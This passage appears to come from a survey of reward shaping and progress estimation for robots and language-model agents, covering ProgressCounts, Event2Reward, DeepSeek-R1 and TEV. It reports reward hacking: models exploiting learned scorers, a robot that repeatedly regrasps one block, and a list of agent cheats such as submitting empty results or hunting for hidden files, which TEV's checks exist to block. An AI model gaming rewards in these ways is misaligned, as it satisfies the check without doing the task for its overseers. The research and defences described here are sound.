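A reward found by search suits one learner in one environment, which is close to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting. This does no harm if the designer uses the reward only to train that learner and scores the result against the original goal. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting to tune for the algorithm. The driving papers with shaped rewards did not do this, so a reader cannot tell whether a reward for staying in the centre of the lane describes what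 the designers wanted or was added only to help the car learn.

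## Progress estimates learned from data or written by language models

Since even specialists choose faulty rewards, researchers have looked for other sources of a progress measure. A learner can derive one from easier tasks, a language model can write one as code, or a model can learn one from robot videos. All three approaches have sped up learning in experiments, and they require much less design work for each new task. People still supply the knowledge of what counts as progress, but they now provide more of it through training data, labels and simulators.

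### Learning a shaping function on easy puzzles

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had an agent learn a shaping function on small puzzles and then use it on a large one. In each puzzle, the agent moves a rod around a square floor with obstacles until the rod's tip touches a target. It can slide the rod one unit lengthwise or sideways, or rotate it. Every action carries a penalty, and only touching the target earns a reward.

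Five beacons on the floor each send out a separate signal that weakens with the square of the distance, and sensors at the rod's tip measure all five. The agent therefore has two descriptions of its situation. The rod's position and angle make up what Konidaris and Barto call the problem-space. They identify the agent's state in one puzzle but mean nothing in the next, where the obstacles and target are elsewhere. The five signal strengths make up the agent-space, and their meaning stays the same in every puzzle.

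Learning goes through four steps:

1. The agent practises in a small puzzle of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units, using the same family of algorithms as the bicycle, and builds a table of state values.
2. It pairs the value of each state it visited with the signals it sensed there, and fits a formula that predicts the value from the signals.
3. It clears the table, keeps the formula and moves on to another small puzzle.
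4. In a test puzzle of 40 by 40 units, the formula supplies a starting value for each state the agent reaches for the first time. Ordinary learning then corrects that value.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, step 4 has the same effect as a shaping reward that uses the formula as its potential.

In the first experiment, one beacon always stood on the target and the other four stood in random places. An untrained agent needed on the order of 100,000 steps to reach the target in the test puzzle for the first time. Practice in a single small puzzle significantly reduced that number, and further practice reduced it again. In the second experiment, three beacons stood at the edges of the floor, to the left of the target, above it and to its right, and none stood on the target itself. The agents did even better, although the relation between signals and value was harder to learn. Konidaris and Barto concluded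 that even an inaccurate estimate helps if the signals contain enough information.

When the trained agents repeated the test puzzle, they were much faster over the first few attempts. But they took slightly longer to settle on a good route than an agent whose table started at a low uniform value, apparently because they had to unlearn some over-optimistic estimates.

Practice on one task helps with another only if the two have something in common. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, call tasks related if they share some features that keep the same meaning across tasks. Value estimates can be reused only if the tasks also reward the same thing. In their example, a robot that has found a heat source in one building learns that its temperature gauge is a good guide, and then searches the next building more efficiently. If its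 next task were to find the coldest room, what it had learned would lead it in the wrong direction.

Konidaris and Barto placed the useful beacons in the same position relative to the target in every puzzle, which made the signals a reliable guide. The rod agent had to learn which beacon to follow and that a strong signal meant the target was close, but a designer still has to choose features like these. Matarić's foraging robots had no progress estimator for an undisturbed search, and a learned formula could have provided one only if some sensor had given an indication of where the pucks were.

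### Reward code from a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text about cups, doors and handles, so they can suggest what progress looks like in a task that no robot has tried. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) has a language model write whole reward functions as code. It trains a policy with each function, then prompts the model with the results to write better ones. This automates the trial and error that most reinforcement learning experts already use to design rewards.

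Training takes the most compute. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) reports Eureka's results on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands, such as lifting a pot or passing an object from one hand to the other. Eureka needed 48 training runs per task to match the rewards written by human experts, and it used 80 in all.

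ProgressCounts, a method by Sarukkai and colleagues, uses the language model only to identify which features of the situation matter, not to set the reward for each. The model receives simulator code listing the available variables, a one-sentence description of the task, and a small library of helper functions, such as one that measures distance. It then writes a progress function, which returns a number for each subtask and indicates whether that number should rise or fall. For swinging a cup by its handles, a good function would return one number for the grip and another for how far the cup has turned.

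The obvious next step would be to add up these numbers and pay the total, but that would bring back the problem of how to weight them. ProgressCounts instead divides the range of each number into bins, with finer bins for later subtasks, and counts how often the learner has reached each resulting bin. If the learner has now reached a bin c times, it receives

total reward = task reward + λ / √c

where λ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit to a bin pays λ, the hundredth pays λ/10 and the ten-thousandth pays λ/100. At first, the hands rarely get hold of the cup, so a firm grip pays well. Once gripping is routine, that bonus has faded, and the large bonuses are for turning the cup. The payments move towards the goal much as they did for Skinner's pigeon, which stopped getting grain for a look at the ball.

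The rule also discourages loops like the one that trapped the bicycle, because each pass through the same bins brings a smaller reward than the one before. But it rewards rarity, which is a sign of progress only because agents early in training seldom reach the later stages. The rule would reward an unusual reading unrelated to success just as much, so the progress function has to leave such readings out.

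For each task, Sarukkai and colleagues had the model write four progress functions, trained a policy with each and kept the best. The average success rate was 59%, which they report as 4% above Eureka and 13% above the expert-written rewards. ProgressCounts matched or beat Eureka on 13 of the 20 tasks and the expert-written rewards on 17. It needed 4 training runs instead of 80, which also makes it practical to train each policy for longer. On one catching task where every other reward scored zero, they trained four policies for two billion steps each, and the best succeeded 55% of the time.

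Both parts of the method contributed. Using the progress numbers directly as rewards gave worse results, and so did counting visits to states grouped by a general-purpose method. The people in the Hungry Thirsty study were similarly weak at setting the sizes of rewards. Sarukkai and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, so their results don't show how well newer models would choose the weights.

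ProgressCounts also depends on a simulator that provides the exact positions of the cup and both hands. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (July 2026), see this as the main limit of reward code. The program measures exactly what it specifies, but it can miss something important if no variable represents it. They describe two later variations. In Code as Reward (2024), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, derives the code from a visual description of the task. In ELEMENTAL (2025), such a model writes only the features, and an algorithm learns from demonstrations how to combine them into a reward. More recent systems mostly estimate progress from camera images, because a robot outside the laboratory has no list of exact variables to read.

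### Four ways to build a progress estimate

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods by how they produce the estimate.

| Construction | How it works | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an existing model | Measure how well the camera image matches the written goal, or how probable the model makes the answer "true" when asked if the task is complete | TOPReward, GVL | The score is not on a scale of progress |
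| Learn from order or comparisons | Treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to the goal, or learn from judgements of which of two states or attempts is better | VIP, Rank2Reward, RL-VLM-F | Time can pass without progress, and a comparison gives no amount |
| Train a model to answer questions about progress | Show a vision-language model many videos together with the right answers | RoboReward, Robometer, ProgressLM | Someone or something has to supply the answers |
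| Write reward code | Have a language model turn the task into a program | Eureka, Text2Reward | The program needs access to the right variables |

Some methods output a score for the present state, and others output the change between two frames. A change is often easier to judge, but small errors accumulate when the changes are added up. If a model compares successive frames 100 times and overestimates each change by 0.01, its total is too high by 1, which is the whole scale from start to finish.

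A progress score based on a single image can be inaccurate because the image may not show what has already happened. When a robot has to pack several objects, picking up the second looks nearly the same as picking up the first. Many systems therefore use a short stretch of recent video, but this doesn't help if the important event happened earlier. Large models can also be too slow to run at every time step while a robot is moving.

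### When later does not mean closer to the goal

Time is the cheapest source of labels. If a successful demonstration starts at time t₀ and ends at time t_S, the usual label for a frame at time t is

progress = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀)

so the first frame gets 0, the middle one 0.5 and the last one 1. Nobody has to look at the video. But if the operator of a 40-second demonstration pauses from second 10 to second 20, the label rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while nothing happens.

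A model trained on many demonstrations can average out some of their pauses. Lost progress is harder to handle because skilled operators seldom drop things, while a robot that is still learning often does. A model trained only on steady success may keep raising its score after the robot drops a cup, which rewards the robot for dropping it.

An experiment with a hand-written reward shows how much damage this can do. Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot!*, had a simulated robot stack four blocks or line them up in a row. The robot received the basic reward for each successful push, grasp or placement, and a grasp counted as successful even if it removed the top block from the stack. In one run, the robot succeeded in 99% of its grasps but never completed the task, because it kept picking up the same block and putting it back in the same spot.

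Hundt and colleagues then measured progress by the height of the stack or the length of the row. Any action that reduced it earned no reward, and the simulator then reset the scene. With the basic reward, the robot had completed stacks in 2% and 13% of tests in two runs. The new rule raised this to between 90% and 95%, and multiplying the reward by the current height raised it to 98%. Some of the gain may have come from the resets, since the robot no longer had to recover from a collapse, although resetting the scene by hand had not made the run with the single block succeed. Stack height worked as a measure of progress because a depth camera can measure it and it drops when the stack falls.

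Few tasks have a convenient number that measures progress. One common way to teach a model about setbacks is to play parts of a demonstration backwards and label them as falling progress, as ReWiND and SARM do. But a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the gripper lowering it neatly to the table, not the cup slipping out and landing on its side. Another approach is to label whole attempts as successes or failures, or to ask which of two attempts went better. This uses real failures but doesn't identify when an attempt went wrong, and one that failed at the last moment may have been going well until then.

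### Event2Reward: learning from labelled mistakes

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) labels events and uses them to compare moments within the same attempt, which avoids having to specify how much progress a robot has lost. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands back on the table, it is hard to say whether the task is now 20% or 30% complete, but it is clearly less complete than before the drop.

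| Event | What happens | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The task stops advancing for a while | The score stays about the same |
| Regression and recovery | The robot loses something it had achieved, then restores it | The score in between is lower than before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | The attempt ends without advancing beyond a certain point | The score never rises above its value at that point |
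| Unrecovered regression | The robot loses something it had achieved and does not restore it | The score after the loss is lower than before |

Nie and colleagues began with 99,198 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, about 47,000 of which were failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol processed each recording twice, first to find possible events and then to refine their times. A person also labelled each retained recording without seeing the model's labels, and third parties reviewed the conflicts. For one source with 8,146 recordings, the person's and the model's labels for the main type of event matched 88% of the time. Reviewers rechecked 1,370 of these recordings and agreed with the person in 1,079 cases and the model in 230.

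The progress model is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It receives the instruction, the first image, a short stretch of recent video and sometimes a picture of the finished task, and it outputs a score p between 0 and 1. Successful attempts without events supply ordinary time labels. For a loss followed by a recovery, training adds the penalty

[ p − min(p_before, p_after) + m ]²

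whenever the expression in brackets is positive. Here p is the score during the loss, p_before and p_after are the scores on either side of it, and m is a required margin. Suppose the scores on either side are 0.60 and 0.65, the margin is 0.1 and the model gives 0.70 while the cup is on the table. The bracket is then 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. It disappears once the score falls to 0.50 or below. The penalty leaves the model free to choose any score in that range, so nobody has to decide how bad the drop was.

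Training has three stages. The model first learns from about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects, using time labels. It then trains on the recordings with events. Finally, it adapts to the target task with a small set of attempts, including flawed ones. After that, the model stays fixed and its score serves as the potential in Ng's formula:

reward = task reward + γ·p_next − p_now

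With γ = 0.99, if dropping the cup lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20, the robot gets a reward of about −0.40, and picking the cup up again gives it about 0.39. A model that had learned only from elapsed time might raise its score from 0.60 to 0.62 during the drop, which would give the robot a reward of about 0.01 for dropping the cup.

Even that mistake would leave the best policy unchanged, because the score is used only as a potential. But a misleading score wastes some of a robot's limited learning time.

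### How much the event labels helped

Nie and colleagues tested the reward on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks divided into four groups. Each robot started with a pretrained policy and learned corrections to it. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after a fixed amount of practice, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
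| Task reward only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Event2Reward did best in all four groups and raised the average by 18 points over the task reward alone. The two other progress models had mixed results. Robometer helped a lot on LIBERO-10 but scored ten points below the task reward alone on the Goal tasks, so adding a learned progress reward can hurt performance. The comparison with Robo-Dopamine is less even because it adapted to each task from one demonstration, whereas Event2Reward and Robometer adapted to each group from the same 200 attempts.

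A separate experiment on four LIBERO-10 tasks tested how the comparisons affected the average success rate over the whole training period.

| Training of the progress model | Average success during learning |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% |
| Time labels and comparisons within attempts | 36.7% |
| The same mix of data as in the row above, with the comparison penalty switched off | 19.1% |

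The last row is the most useful control. It rules out the possibility that the improvement came simply from mixing in the additional recordings.

Training only on comparisons in this stage didn't work either. The resulting model put more moments in the right order than the other models did, but its scores were all close to zero and varied by only 0.002 within an average attempt, so the shaping reward was too weak to guide learning. The time labels, despite their faults, gave the scores a usable scale.

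Even with both kinds of training, the model got only 54% of the comparisons right on new attempts with unrecovered losses, compared with 42% when trained on time labels alone. It still nearly doubled the average success rate. This seems to be an example of what Zhang and colleagues warn about in their survey, that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully.

The large collection of labelled recordings added little to success on the Object tasks. When Nie and colleagues skipped the second stage of training, success fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%, less than the spread between runs, and was still much higher than with Robometer. Both versions had adapted to the target tasks using attempts with event labels, so a few examples of mistakes in the task itself may matter more than tens of thousands from elsewhere.

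On real robot arms, the progress model adapted to each task from five successful and five flawed attempts, and a person needed about a minute to label the events. The robots then trained for 30 minutes, including the time spent computing rewards.

| Reward | Three precise insertion tasks | Three object manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
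| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Each figure averages three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts after each run. The manipulation robots built on a policy that already had general training, which helps explain why they did fairly well with the task reward alone. In a further test, a robot took 15 minutes to learn to insert a plug ten times in a row with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes without it. Each time comes from a single run, so the ratio between them is uncertain.

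### A benchmark with errors and recovery

Success in training is an indirect test of a progress model. A direct test needs videos with known progress. The usual measure, Value-Order Correlation, checks whether the model's scores rise in the order of the frames. Like the usual labels, it treats later frames as further along in the task, so it penalizes a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake.

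*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a dataset of 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in all, of a robot doing two tasks: turning parcels so that their labels face up, and scanning medicine bottles before putting them in a basket. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset includes setbacks and recoveries but no recordings in which the robot fails the task.

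Wang and colleagues turn these labels into a progress target for every frame. The target rises steadily through each stage. During an error it falls, at most as fast as it had been rising, and afterwards it climbs more steeply to reach the end of the stage on time. For example, if a stage takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, with an error from frame 40 to frame 60, the target rises to 0.35, falls to 0.30 and then climbs at twice its earlier rate. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts and how fast the target had been rising, not on how much of the task the error undid, so a missed grasp can lower the target as much as a dropped bottle.

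The REMORA model keeps a memory of past camera images and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If the current image could belong to an early stage or a late one, the probabilities may have one peak at 0.3 and another at 0.7. REMORA chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate, because averaging the two peaks would give 0.5, which fits neither stage.

| Average error, in percentage points of progress | Parcels | Bottles |
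|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| REMORA, using the median instead of the closest peak | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| SARM, trained on the same targets | 1.77 | 3.47 |

Only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contains a mistake, so the parcel results almost entirely reflect steady success. In the bottle test, 25 of 120 recordings contain mistakes, and choosing the closest peak nearly halved the error. This supports the idea that a model needs to keep track of its earlier estimates when something goes wrong.

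REMORA's advantage over SARM on the bottles was small, and SARM was better at ordering the moments of each recording, with a correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. REMORA's scores changed much more smoothly from frame to frame, however. Separate results for the frames with errors would have been more informative, since these make up only about 3% of the labelled bottle footage. Wang and colleagues did not train a robot with these estimates, so the effect on learning is untested.

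### Where the knowledge comes from now

These systems still depend on someone knowing what counts as progress, but they differ in how much of that knowledge people have to supply again for each new task.

| System | Supplied for each new task | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rod agent | Beacons in the right positions | Easier puzzles that share the same signals |
| ProgressCounts | One sentence | A simulator with exact variables, helper functions, and the language model's training |
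| Event2Reward on real robots | Ten attempts and about a minute of event labelling | 20,000 hours of video and 72,592 recordings with checked labels |
| REMORA | Stage and error labels for more than 1,000 recordings | A pretrained robot model |

One sentence or one minute is far less work than Matarić put into her conditions and estimators. The preparation is much larger than hers, but many tasks can share it. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that a person can write the helper functions for a family of tasks in minutes. The preparation can be reused only if the next task belongs to the same family.

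Instructions to annotators must define what counts as progress, as designers of earlier progress estimators had to. Matarić counted getting closer to home as progress only if the robot had a puck. Nie and colleagues decided that waiting is not necessarily a stall if the task requires it, and that a missed grasp loses progress only if the robot was already holding the object. Wang and colleagues treat an empty grasp as an error, during which progress falls. The two groups, working at the same time, thus made opposite choices about one of the most common mistakes a robot makes, and a model trained on either set of labels will reflect that choice in its rewards.

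Such a choice is also harder to find afterwards in a network with billions of parameters. Anyone could read Matarić's homing estimator, or a progress function that a language model has written as code, and see why a robot had lost a point. The network's rule exists only as a tendency learned from thousands of examples, so the designer has to discover it by testing the model on mistakes, and needs recordings of the mistakes that would reveal it.

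Event2Reward and ProgressCounts also add their rewards to the task's own reward, so something still has to detect when the robot has finished. Hundt and colleagues could use the height of the stack for this as well. Packing a suitcase or tidying a room has no such measure, and a person would have to define "finished" before any of these methods could start.

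## Language-model training with and without rewards for intermediate steps

Some language models have learned difficult skills from rewards based almost entirely on the final result. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to solve competition mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, and explained why it did not reward intermediate steps. This approach fails on long computer tasks that a model almost never completes. For those tasks, researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in 2026 that rewarding measured progress works better, although their direct comparison was small.

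### Two views of built-in knowledge

The disagreement over how much prior knowledge to build in is older than language models. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) concluded that very few methods that work on small problems scale to large ones, and that researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate. They wanted designers to supply bias, meaning knowledge that steers the learner towards some solutions over others. Their remedies included starting with easy problems (shaping in Skinner's sense), rewarding steps in the right direction, splitting up the task, imitation, and reflexes that keep a new learner out of trouble.

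They had examined several working systems, including OBELIX and Matarić's foraging robots, and found that every one needed extra knowledge. They acknowledged that adding this knowledge took more human effort and made the system less autonomous. Their case is strongest when experience is scarce. Each foraging robot's battery lasted less than 20 minutes, and they thought a robot without built-in knowledge had no chance of learning anything worthwhile in that time.

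Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that researchers build their own knowledge into systems because it helps right away, as if computing power would stay the same. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the hand-built systems stop improving and are overtaken by search and learning, which can use the extra power. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

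He argues that built-in knowledge and the use of more computing power compete for researchers' time in practice, and that such knowledge complicates methods in ways that make them harder to scale. He gives four fields as evidence and doesn't look for counterexamples. He doesn't claim that built-in knowledge is useless, or that it must conflict with using more computing power.

A comparison at a single budget can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect built-in knowledge to help a learner with little experience or computing power. If a learner with built-in knowledge kept its lead as computing power grew many times over, that would be evidence against Sutton. Evidence against Kaelbling and colleagues would be a learner that mastered a complex task without built-in knowledge, using a practical amount of experience.

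Their survey includes a fairly close case, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. A version that received little more than the raw position played respectably. Versions that also received hand-made descriptions of the position did much better, and the one with the most practice, 1.5 million games, lost to top professionals by only one point over 40 games. The designer's knowledge went into the input, while the learning signal was only who won. That signal was enough partly because every game of backgammon ends, so the program received it regularly.

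### A reward for the final answer

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far learned only to continue text. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and called the result R1-Zero. Its reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

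- The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer. A program compared the model's number with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests.
- The format reward was for placing the reasoning between markers that separate it from the answer.

The format reward concerns only the layout, so neither part depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage of

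Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless detour in a correct solution earns as much credit as the key idea. Credit assignment then depends on repetition, because detours also appear in wrong answers, and over many questions their credit and blame tend to cancel. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million answers, which gave plenty of opportunity for this.

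On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer and increasingly included checks of earlier work and alternative approaches, which the training did not directly reward. DeepSeek-R1, a later model built with the same methods and some additions, solved 75% of the 2025 exam. Guo and colleagues chose that exam because it came out after training, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the result.

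### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

The alternative is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues tried one early on and gave three reasons for dropping it:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The model in training learns to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

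Robot designers faced the same difficulties, but a page of algebra has no numbered cells like the corridor's, and the value of one line can depend on what comes later. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model starts solving an equation with nested square roots by squaring both sides. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so whether this is a good move or part of a mistake depends on whether the model later discards them, which a scorer can't determine from the opening lines alone. Later, the model stops to recheck its work. A scorer designed to reward steady progress might penalise this, even though checking often leads to the right answer.

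The risk of exploitation also applies to learned models that score only the final answer, so Guo and colleagues avoided those too for reasoning questions. They later used learned models to reward answers to general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer training could lead the language model to exploit the scoring model. Their objection is therefore to learned scoring models, and it would not apply in the same way to a step reward that a program computes by exact rules.

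They give no figures for the process reward model and say their failure does not prove such models can't work. In their experience, the model was good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search, but it improved training too little to justify the extra computing.

Rewarding only the answer has a weakness too. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, points out that flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, whereas in a proof every step has to be correct. A reward for such an answer is fortuitous, like the foraging robot's reward for wandering into its home region. A blind guess would earn the reward one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost never on an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

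### What people still supplied

R1-Zero learned without worked examples written for the purpose, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code. According to Guo and colleagues, this earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

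The starting model made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully, and the longer answers became repetitive. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions.

People also supplied questions with known answers, tests for the code, and the instruction to reason before answering. Guo and colleagues consider reliable checking essential, and they don't yet see a dependable way to use the method for tasks such as writing, which have no fixed rule for judging the result.

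Both sides of the older debate can cite R1-Zero as support. Nobody told it how to reason, and Sutton counts learning from huge training sets among the general methods he favours. But learning to continue human writing is also a form of imitation, which Kaelbling and colleagues listed as a remedy for the difficulty of learning from a blank slate.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company added more human guidance, beginning with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. After that first stage, AIME accuracy was 59.0%, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and further training raised the score to 79.8%. On a Chinese high-school olympiad, R1-Zero still scored higher than the finished R1, 88.1% to 78.8%. Adding a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language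 also lowered accuracy slightly. These losses fit Sutton's view that human patterns can limit what a learner achieves, but the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Smaller models did better by imitation than by reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME through large-scale reinforcement learning, while one of the same size trained only to copy R1's solutions reached 72.6%. The second model benefited greatly from ready-made knowledge, much of which R1 had produced through its own learning.

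It is hard to say how typical DeepSeek's choice was. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not revealed how they built o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which are reasoning models from the same period. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether those companies rewarded intermediate steps.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-R1 less in software engineering, where Guo and colleagues used little of it because checking each attempt took too long. Longer tasks pose another problem for agents, language models that work by running commands and reading the results. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

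The table shows how often this happens if all tasks are equally hard.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 8 attempts fail | All 16 fail | All 24 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 3.2% | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME and wrote 16 answers to each question, so at that success rate nearly every group would have contained a correct answer. The 3.2% figure comes from *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 1,170 long computer tasks for training agents. It is the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, before any training on those tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the share of wasted groups is larger than the table suggests for the same average success rate.

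Some researchers discard these groups and draw new ones. That works when failures are rare, but on long tasks it wastes much of the computation, especially early in training. Hu and colleagues rewarded progress as well.

### A progress score computed from a known answer

They build each task starting from its answer. For a task about a shop's records, a program generates a complete and consistent set of customers, products and sales, writes it out as ordinary files, and then damages the files in known ways, such as by adding duplicate records. The agent has to rebuild a clean database from the damaged files. The grading program keeps the undamaged version, so it can check the intermediate tables as well as the final result.

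Another task, built the same way, shows how exact this can be. The agent has to reconstruct a fictitious company's accounts from several filings. One year's cash appears in different places as $239 million, $243 million, $246 million and $230 million, because of an original error, a faulty correction, a corrected data feed and a quarterly report. A policy document explains which source takes priority, which makes $246 million the right answer.

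To measure progress, a program divides the work into checkable parts. Each part v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. The program compares the agent's files with the correct ones and gives each part a score from 0 to 1. The progress score of a workspace s is then

Φ(s) = sum over all parts v of w_v × (lowest score among v and everything v depends on)

In an invented example, a product table has a weight of 0.3, a sales table 0.4, and monthly totals, which depend on both tables, 0.3. The product table and the totals are correct, but the sales table is only half right. Because the totals depend on the sales table, they also count as half right, so the progress score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.65. If the agent then overwrites the sales table with an empty one, the score drops to 0.3.

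Using the lowest score acts as an activation condition, because totals get no credit until the tables behind them have some correct content. This program can calculate setbacks from the files, whereas robot progress models have to estimate them from camera images.

After each turn, in which the agent writes some text and may run a command, it receives a quarter of the change in Φ. The untouched workspace has a score of 0, so the changes add up to the final score, and the reward for a whole attempt is

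R = (1 if the agent submits a correct result, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final workspace)

Training credits each turn with the rewards from that point on, relative to the group's average at the same turn, so a late mistake doesn't benefit from progress the agent made earlier. In R1-Zero's training, GRPO instead gave every part of an answer the same credit.

Hu and colleagues examined 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the shop task, half from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half from the trained one. All 192 attempts failed, so the model would have learned nothing from a completion reward, but the progress scores differed within every group. In one attempt, the trained model rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it. The trained model failed all 96 of its attempts, so learning from progress had not yet taught it to finish this task.

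### Why the best policy may change

The shaping theorem requires a potential of zero in every final state, but meeting this requirement would again give all failed attempts the same total reward. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final score and accept that this changes the goal. Kwon and colleagues had also wanted partial completion to count for robots whose tasks turned out to be impossible.

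The progress score is 1 whenever the grading program accepts the result, so a successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one earns at most 0.25. In any single attempt, finishing the task therefore earns more than collecting partial credit without finishing.

The average reward over many attempts can still be higher for a policy that completes fewer tasks. A policy that never finishes but always gets 90% of the way averages 0.225 per attempt. One that finishes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, and would have to finish 18% of the time to match the first. Hu and colleagues prove that their reward can never rank a policy higher if its success rate is at least 20 percentage points lower. This is a weak guarantee for a model that succeeds in about 3% of attempts. They rely more on the final test, which counts only completed tasks and would reveal whether a model had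 learned to stop before finishing.

The weight of 0.25 does not limit the progress score's influence in a group where every attempt fails, because the GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight. The progress score then becomes the entire goal for that group, so a flaw in it could mislead the agent when there are no successes to correct it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yu Wang, who found that agents trained with GRPO collapsed when an added reward that did not match the task became the entire goal in this way.

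### Defences against gaming

Hu and colleagues admit a task to the collection only if it passes eight automatic checks. The most important ones for the progress score are these:

- Fourteen ways of cheating, such as submitting an empty result, copying the input or looking for hidden files, must all earn a progress score of zero.
- The score must rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when the agent destroys finished work.
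- Two separately written solvers must produce identical results. If they disagree, the task description is probably ambiguous, and the task is out.
- The solvers, the final checker and the progress scorer must share no code, so that an error in one does not carry over to another.

The formula also removes any gain from loops like the one in the bicycle example, since rebuilding a deleted table only restores the reward lost by deleting it. Because the score depends only on the files, the agent can do the parts in any workable order and earn the same total.

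The checks cover only the ways of cheating that someone has thought of, and a model trained for much longer might find another. Still, exact comparison with the correct files gives the model fewer ways to cheat than a learned judge would, which largely answers DeepSeek's objection that models learn to exploit step scorers. The workflow also defines what a step is, which DeepSeek had found hard to do for reasoning in general.

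### How much the progress reward helped

The direct comparison used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 264 of the easier tasks. Hu and colleagues then tested the model on 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks written by experts, with five attempts at each. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Reward in training | GPU-hours per training step | Average score | Average of the best score in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
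|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 |
| Completion only | 16.7 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 |
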